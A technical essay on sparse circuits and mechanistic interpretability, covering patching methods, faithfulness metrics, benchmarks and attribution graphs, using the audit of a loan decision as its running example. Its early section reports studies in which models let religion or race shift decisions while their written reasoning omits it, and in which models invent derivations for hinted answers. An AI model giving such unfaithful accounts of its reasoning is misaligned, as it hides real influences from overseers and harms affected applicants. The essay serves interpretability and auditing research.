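# Sparse circuits in language models and the verification of specific decisions

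## What does it mean to verify one decision by its circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The billions of numerical weights behind those scores are set by training, not written by hand, so a reader cannot follow how the network arrived at an answer as a programmer can follow ordinary code. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reconstruct the computation, and much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark or naming the capital of a state.

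Some researchers hope that an auditor could take a single output of a model, trace the circuit behind it and judge whether the model reached that output in an acceptable way. For example, if a lender gave a model an applicant's income, debts and personal statement and got back the word "reject", an auditor would try to check that refusal by tracing its circuit. But a circuit may look plausible and still misdescribe what the network did, which is the problem of faithfulness. Methods that work on small models and short prompts also may not carry over to the large models that people use.

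### Why the model's written reasoning is not enough

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it would be the easiest way to check a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined what models leave out of this text when deciding on loans. They generated pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, submitted them to seven models from 2025, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions without appearing as a reason in the text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected another with identical financial details that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. In its written reasoning, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application but as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved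 the other, and it never cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses to pairs where the decision flipped.

A shift of 3.7 points is small, and Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias", whether or not it is unfair. Their method also depends on the rewritten applications differing only in the intended attribute. An automated quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes, but some flawed pairs may have passed.

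Other studies suggest the same, though. In a hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a model gave Black and female candidates a 10–11% higher interview rate, and monitoring the chain of thought did not detect this bias on the 63 résumés where the demographic signal flipped the decision. Other experiments plant a hint to the answer in the question and test whether the model acknowledges it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result that reasoning models do so less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that invent a derivation for the hinted answer, and models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written steps. Some models produce "thinking" text before the visible answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that this text often acknowledges a hint that the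 answer omits. These rates are based on keyword matching, so they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes current chains of thought as informative about behaviours such as deception, but calls full reliance on them "a brittle strategy". Models also differ widely in what they mention. Arcuschin and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Written reasoning is itself an output of the network, and a model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem but also use something they omit. Finding the omission requires evidence from altered inputs or from the network's internals.

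### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain, each layer adds its result to what is already there, and they call this running sum the residual stream. There is one such stream for each token position. If $r^{(i)}$ stands for the stream after layer $i$, then

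$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. One head might carry the size of the applicant's debt from the middle of the application to the final position, where the decision falls due. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the stream at that position, and it adds a weighted combination of these activations back to the stream.

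At the last position, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. In circuit research, a decision is one such output on one input. Researchers usually measure it by the logit difference, which for the loan is the logit of "reject" minus the logit of "approve". A difference of 4.0 means that the model gives "reject" about 55 times the probability of "approve", since $e^{4.0} \approx 55$. A negative difference means that "approve" is more probable. Because a decision is a single output, its circuit may leave out earlier reasoning. If a model first writes several hundred tokens of reasoning, its final word may only repeat a conclusion already in the text, and a circuit for that word will reveal little about how the model reached it.

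### Neurons, features and superposition

A single neuron in a network rarely corresponds to a single concept, such as debt or religion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for the name of a city in one text, a date in another and a piece of program code in a third. An auditor who sees such a neuron active on a loan application learns very little about what information the model used.

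The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature, in this literature, is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable concept. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others that overlap with it. This interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, or absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

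*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features stored in a single number. If one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, a decoder that can cut off negative values recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Whether a feature counts as present therefore depends partly on the decoder used to read it.

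A neuron can have several meanings even without superposition. Features at right angles to one another may not line up with individual neurons, and then each neuron responds to a mixture of features, as Shi and colleagues point out. Superposition in large language models also remains a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Still, many researchers suspect that neurons are poor units and replace them with features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a transcoder imitates the MLP's computation in a similar way. Others doubt that the replacement is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained small circuits from the original neurons.

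### Circuits and the interventions that test them

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons, attention heads or features, and its edges are causal connections between them. Researchers define nodes at different levels of detail. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with almost all weights fixed at zero. They count each neuron and attention channel once for all positions, and they also count every point where a layer takes input from the residual stream or adds to it. Two circuits of a dozen nodes from different studies may therefore be very different objects.

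To find out whether a node matters, researchers change its activation and measure how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but if a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, the rest of the network then receives a value that never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which keeps its typical level but removes whatever was specific to the input. The choice of dataset matters because an average over loan applications preserves what they all have in common, while an average over general text does not.

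Activation patching replaces a node's activation with its value from one specific other input. In the loan example, an auditor would run the model on a twin application that contains the sentence about religion, record a node's activation, and insert it into the run on the application without the sentence. If the logit difference changes, the node carries information that differs between the two applications and affects the decision.

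Patching can't show whether a decision depends on something the two inputs share. If both inputs list the same income, the income nodes have the same activations, so patching them changes nothing even if the refusal depends on them. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with a Python task in which a model had to recall whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name forward. They found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but they thought the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and relied on mean ablation instead.

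### Two scores for a circuit

Ablation leads to the two standard scores. Write $C$ for the circuit, $\overline{C}$ for everything outside it, $M$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every node ablated. Let $m(\cdot)$ be the average logit difference when only the named part runs normally. In the version that Arora and colleagues use,

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

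$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference in favour of "reject" is 4.0 for the full model, 0.4 for the fully ablated model, and 3.7 for the circuit alone. The faithfulness score is $(3.7 - 0.4)/(4.0 - 0.4) = 3.3/3.6$, or about 0.92. Subtracting 0.4 excludes the part of the difference that is present even without the circuit.

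Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left running, so lower is better, despite the name. If the logit difference falls to 0.9, the score is $0.5/3.6$, about 0.14, and little of the preference for refusal remains. If it falls only to 2.9, the score is 0.69, and the rest of the network can produce most of that preference by another route. Faithfulness and completeness scores can both be high because networks contain redundant pathways.

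*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports such cases, using the probability of the expected token in place of the logit difference. Across 16 prompts, circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01 and a median completeness of 0.12, yet for some prompts a circuit that reproduced the prediction could be removed with much of the probability left intact. (A faithfulness score above 1 arises when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance.)

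*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an older, stricter criterion, under which a circuit is complete if, for every subset of its nodes, deleting that subset from the circuit leaves about the same performance as deleting it from the full model. The completeness score above covers only one of these deletions, the removal of the entire circuit. This is a reasonable shortcut because a circuit of 20 nodes has over a million subsets.

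Either score also depends on how researchers ablate activations and average the results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that substituting activations from other prompts gives systematically lower faithfulness than substituting the mean, and that computing a percentage for each prompt before averaging gives substantially higher figures than averaging first. A score of 0.92 therefore means little without these details. It is also evidence rather than proof, since a circuit may reproduce the model's output through steps the model did not take.

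### What a person may want to verify

An applicant, a bank's auditor and a regulator may all want to "verify" the refusal and mean different things by it.

Someone verifying a decision may want to know whether the answer is correct. If the lender's rule is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed a fixed share of income, simple arithmetic is enough to check the answer without a circuit. Where nobody can check the answer directly, as with a forecast that the applicant will default, a circuit could help by showing that the model picked out the right figures and combined them in the right way. It could not show that the figures were true, so a mistyped income can still lead to a wrong refusal even if the calculation is sound.

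The question may instead be whether the model reached the refusal for acceptable reasons. People have to decide which reasons are acceptable, but this is the question where a circuit can add the most. The circuit would have to show that nodes for debt and income drive the preference for "reject", and also that no path runs to the output from the sentence about religion, or from a name or address that stands in for it. The second claim is much harder to show because it also covers everything outside the circuit. In the worked example, the circuit accounts for all but 0.3 of the logit difference. An influence of that size can change the outcome for an applicant at 0.2 but not for one at 4.0, and applicants near the line are presumably the ones whose decisions flip when a sentence changes. An auditor would therefore want a low completeness score as well as a high faithfulness score, and would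 patch in activations from the religious twin to check that the logit difference does not change.

The remaining question is whether small changes to the input would reverse the refusal. Without using a circuit, Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved formally worded loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, mostly without citing tone as a reason. But output tests cover only the changes someone thinks to try. A circuit might help identify which changes could reverse the decision. To do so, it would need to show how the important nodes behave as the input varies, including where they cross a threshold.

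Gao and colleagues give a small example of such a prediction. They studied how a model decides whether to close a nested list in Python code and found that the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should then dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

A decision can have some of these properties without the others. A refusal can be correct by the lender's rule even if it was based on the applicant's religion. A refusal based only on debt and income can still change to an approval when the applicant lists the same two figures in a different order.

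### One application or all of them

A circuit may explain a model's answer to one input or support a claim about a whole class of inputs, and these require different evidence. Arora and colleagues provided some of both. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. By hand, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". After analyzing this single prompt, they varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of the same kind. For most of them, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The result supports a general claim, but only about one neuron and one style of question. It doesn't show whether the other 22 neurons keep their roles when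 the city is not Dallas.

Gao and colleagues searched for one set of nodes that performs a task across all its prompts, so the circuit describes the task rather than any single answer. They also checked what some of the nodes respond to across the whole range of training text, and some, but not all, kept the meaning they had on the task. A node that tracks debt in loan applications could likewise track something else in a medical record.

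The loan applicant needs the local claim, that the circuit explains the model's decision on her application. An average faithfulness score of 0.92 over thousands of applications does not establish this, because the circuit may fit most of them well and hers badly. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's model ever uses religion needs the general claim. Examining individual refusals and finding no use of religion cannot fully establish that claim, however many are examined, because the relevant nodes and edges can change from one application to the next.

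## How are the components behind an output found?

Someone has to find the circuit before a claim can be checked, whether the claim concerns one refusal or every refusal a lender has issued. In an ordinary trained model, researchers usually run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy activations from one run into the other, and keep the components that change the answer most. Then they ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour remains.

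In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described this procedure, which several groups had already carried out by hand, and automated part of it. Much of the later work is about how to score the components, since measuring each one exactly is too slow for large models.

### Choosing a contrast, a metric and a unit

One of the most studied examples is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". A contrasting prompt swaps the roles of the two names so that "John" becomes the right answer. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the loan example, the contrasting prompt could be the twin application that includes the sentence about religion.

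The choice of second input limits what a circuit can explain. If the second IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the search is for whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that this is a different task from producing the right name. Patching also misses whatever the two inputs share, so patching with the religious twin alone cannot reveal everything that causes the refusal.

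Some behaviours have more than two candidate answers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers measured this behaviour by subtracting the total probability of the earlier years from that of the later years.

Researchers have to decide what counts as a node in the circuit. Whole attention heads and MLP layers give a graph small enough to search edge by edge. Neurons or SAE features give a more detailed circuit, but there are far more of them to score.

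### Exact patching and automated pruning

The most direct method patches every node in turn. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the contrasting one, $m(x)$ for the model's logit difference on $x$, and $v(x)$ for the activation of node $v$. The score of the node is the amount by which the logit difference falls when the node takes its value from the other run:

$$c(v) = m(x) - m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

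Researchers average this effect over many pairs of inputs to measure whether the behaviour depends on the node. They can also patch in the other direction, running the model on $x'$ and restoring one activation from $x$, to measure whether the node can bring the behaviour back.

Scoring takes a separate run of the model for every node and every pair. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored only the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and their slowest task took 97 minutes. Scoring the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at the same speed would take around a month.

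Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), removes edges instead of ranking nodes. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, testing each node's incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, it replaces the signal with its value from the contrasting input and measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. If the replacement increases that distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge. All earlier deletions stay in place during later tests. On the war-dates task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

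ACDC saves researchers much manual work, and it tests each edge in a network without the edges it has already deleted. But it still has to run the model again for each edge, and its results depend on the settings. Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result. They also tried it on two tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zero. With an ordinary model, nobody has the correct circuit to compare against, so it is hard to tell which setting to trust.

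### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. The gradient $\partial m / \partial v$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation of $v$ changes slightly. A backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives this rate for every node at once. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations gives the estimated effect of patching:

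$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{x}$$

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of how many nodes the model has. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges.

The estimate is good only if the gradient stays about the same between the two activations. Suppose the logit difference rises by one for each unit of a node's activation up to 2.5 and then stays flat. If the activation is 5 on the original application and 0 on its twin, patching the node lowers the logit difference by 2.5. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so attribution patching gives the node a score of zero. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts and found almost no correlation (0.006) between their scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2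 Large.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{IG}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v = v_\alpha} d\alpha, \qquad v_\alpha = v(x') + \alpha\,\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)$$

In the example, five points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the score is 2.0, fairly close to the true 2.5. With enough points, the integral for a single neuron would equal the exact patching effect. Doing this for each neuron separately would take even more computation than patching, so implementations move many activations together and use few points. One variant interpolates between the activations, one layer at a time. Another, which Mueller and colleagues call EAP-IG-inputs, interpolates between the two inputs, so the computation it needs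 does not grow with the number of layers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, lists EAP with integrated gradients as its recommended default.

EAP-IG can still rank edges badly at small circuit sizes, where the ranking matters most. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC on one task. In the four largest of the five models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to produce a faithful circuit.

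RelP (relevance patching) goes back to a single backward pass but changes how the pass treats the network's nonlinear operations. It keeps certain quantities fixed at the values they have on the current input: the weights that say how much each attention head draws from each position, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and part of the neurons' activation function. The score has the same form as before:

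$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{\text{fixed}}$ is the logit difference computed with those quantities held constant. One nonlinearity remains, because the MLPs in models such as Llama multiply together two quantities that both depend on the input. If $h = (ax)(bx) = abx^2$, the gradient times the input is $2abx^2$, twice the value of $h$. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so that scores do not double at every MLP they pass through.

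For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the test covered only the IOI task. RelP also holds the attention weights fixed, so if a neuron affects the refusal by making a later head attend to the applicant's debt, RelP does not measure that effect.

### When components cover for one another

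Even exact scores can mislead, because patching one component at a time misses how components interact. In GPT-2 Small, a few "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in IOI. When researchers ablate them, backup heads that had been doing little take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that exact patching wrongly ranked the backups above the main name movers, with scores of 0.74 and 0.14. When they held downstream components at their original values to prevent compensation, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. An auditor who patched one component at a time could likewise miss the main route by which religion affects a refusal.

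Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them, and learns which sets reduce the behaviour most. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 14–16 minutes on the task where exact patching took 97, but it was slower than exact patching on smaller models. They also measured how much patching one task's circuit damages performance on other tasks. For several older methods, patching the circuit damaged other tasks more than the target task in at least one case, presumably because the methods had picked heads the model uses for almost everything. An auditor may find that a refusal depends on such a head without learning anything about why the model refused.

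### Heads, features or neurons

A circuit of attention heads is easy to search but hard to read, since a single head may do different things on different inputs. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find smaller units with clearer meanings. An SAE takes an activation vector $z$ from the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, from which it rebuilds the vector:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

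The function $g$ usually sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat{z}$ close to $z$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, for example by adding a penalty on their total size. Each feature corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the model's activation space. An SAE eight times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers, and only a small share of the features are active on any token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

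In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues used such features as the nodes of circuits and scored them with integrated gradients. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so they treated the error, $z - \hat{z}$, as another node that a circuit may include. If a loan circuit needs that node to reproduce the refusal, the refusal depends partly on something no feature describes. SAEs also take time and computing power to train, and one concept may be spread over several features.

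It isn't clear that SAE features are better units than the entries of the ordinary activation vector. Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that holds a given piece of information, and tested their choice by swapping that part between two inputs. For the answer to a multiple-choice science question in Llama 3.1 8B, swapping selected SAE features gave the predicted output 74% of the time on average across layers, compared with 85% for selected entries of the activation vector.

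### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared SAE features with the wrong neurons. In each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons each compute an activation, and a matrix then mixes these activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The earlier studies used those 4,096 outputs, while Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which creates pressure during training for meanings to line up with individual neurons, but not with individual outputs.

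They tested this on subject–verb agreement with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The contrasting input begins with "The secretary". Three other templates used a plain subject or added a relative clause. For each template, they scored nodes on 300 pairs of sentences, took the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit, and used mean ablation to measure its faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

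With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at a similar quality, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP eliminated this remaining difference in size. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the method needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues saw a similar advantage for MLP activations in Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters.

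Some of the neurons the researchers found made sense for the task, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the subject, the high-scoring neurons are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is singular or plural, while those at the last word before the verb are in late layers and track the verb's form. The connections are harder to interpret because there are so many. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to look through, although someone could look through 200 neurons in an afternoon.

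In a second experiment, the researchers left out the contrasting sentence and scored each neuron against an activation of zero. The circuits of neurons were again small, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Leaving out the contrast is useful for decisions that have no natural contrasting sentence, although the test sentences still came from the same four templates and the evaluation compared two forms of one verb.

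The 257-neuron capitals circuit for Dallas also came from a prompt without a contrast. Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits instead of a logit difference, and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons that scored highly on every dataset and so did not seem specific to the question. To test the six groups of neurons they had picked out by hand, they steered each group, which means they multiplied its activations by a constant. Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as its label would suggest. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

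The exception was the group labelled "state", whose neurons had fitting descriptions and high scores, but no multiplier the researchers tried changed the top answer. A description alone is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does. In the successful cases, the researchers chose a multiplier for each group between −4 and 4, and a value such as −4 may push neurons far outside their normal range. A changed answer then shows that the neurons can influence the output, but not that they produced the original answer, which ablation tests more directly.

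### How the methods compare on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because research groups had been testing their methods on different tasks with different metrics. Its circuit track uses IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard sets of school-level science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data.

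A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far the circuits depart from the model in either direction, so zero is best. In their first tests, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both measures. Exact edge patching did best on IOI in GPT-2 Small but not in Qwen 2.5, where its CMD was 0.49 against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. It was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. RelP, which Arora and colleagues added later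 for Llama 3.1 8B, had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain EAP. Its advantage therefore seems to apply to neurons rather than to the large components that MIB uses.

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from two ideas in particular. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign.

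*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. Its method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the activations of components ranked too low to be in a circuit of that size with those from the contrasting input, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer.

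A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves call this a flaw in the metric and add that CPR gives little weight to small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits with their own on the benchmark's public test data. CMD averaged about 0.92 for the Matryoshka circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner's across 12 combinations of model and task, but the Matryoshka circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

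CMD is the more relevant score for checking a decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the evidence for refusal slightly outweighs the evidence for approval. A circuit that omits the components favouring approval could get an excellent CPR, but it would make a close decision look obvious.

### What these tasks leave untested

The tasks have short prompts, usually built from templates, and right answers that are known in advance. The metric compares one or two tokens with an alternative. Most tasks also come with a contrasting input, a nearly identical prompt that has a different answer. These features make the experiments easy to control, but a loan application has few of them. It may run to several pages and contain several reasons to refuse, and it may be unclear which ones to vary.

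The science questions come closest to a realistic task, although the model only has to choose one of four letters. The methods do worse on these questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.01 or less for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI and arithmetic, but 0.22 on the difficult science questions.

MIB also concentrates on tasks that the models do well. According to Arad and colleagues, it focuses on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, and its other track discards every example that the model gets wrong. This is sensible because a model that can't do arithmetic may have no arithmetic circuit to find. But good scores on MIB are therefore weak evidence that the same methods can find the components behind a mistaken refusal.

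## How does an attribution graph explain one answer?

The searches so far mostly look for components that matter across many prompts of one kind, and most need a contrasting input. An applicant who wants to know why a model refused her loan has one prompt and one answer, and she needs the steps between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method that draws such steps as an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

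Researchers build a more readable substitute for part of the model, draw an attribution graph of the substitute, and then intervene on the original model to test whether the graph describes it too. They developed this method on a small 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

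### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a few active features, so it can replace the MLP in the calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

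$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

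A cross-layer transcoder makes the graphs shorter because its features write to many layers at once. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, which keeps it from being drowned out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. The longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement.

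The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training transcoders for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 3,800 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Anthropic later released its tracing tools as open source, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic and four other organisations replicated and extended the work.

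Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Still, a replacement that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

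### Error nodes and frozen attention

To correct the replacement model's errors, the researchers build a separate version of it for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position. They then add each difference back as a fixed quantity, called an error node. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original.

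This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models take the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that matches a complicated one at a single point and may diverge from it on either side of that point.

They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each position) and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values on this prompt, as in RelP.

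Freezing them makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The output of an attention head at position $p$ is

$$o_p = \sum_q \alpha_{pq}\,W_{OV}\,x_q$$

where $x_q$ is the (normalised) stream at position $q$ and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. The weights $\alpha_{pq}$ normally depend on the stream as well, in a complicated way. Once they are constants, the head only multiplies and adds. Normalisation likewise becomes division by a constant. The MLPs would be the remaining obstacle, but the features have taken their place, and any influence that passes through an intermediate feature appears in the graph as two edges instead of one. Doubling the activation of a feature therefore doubles its direct contribution to every later feature.

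The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

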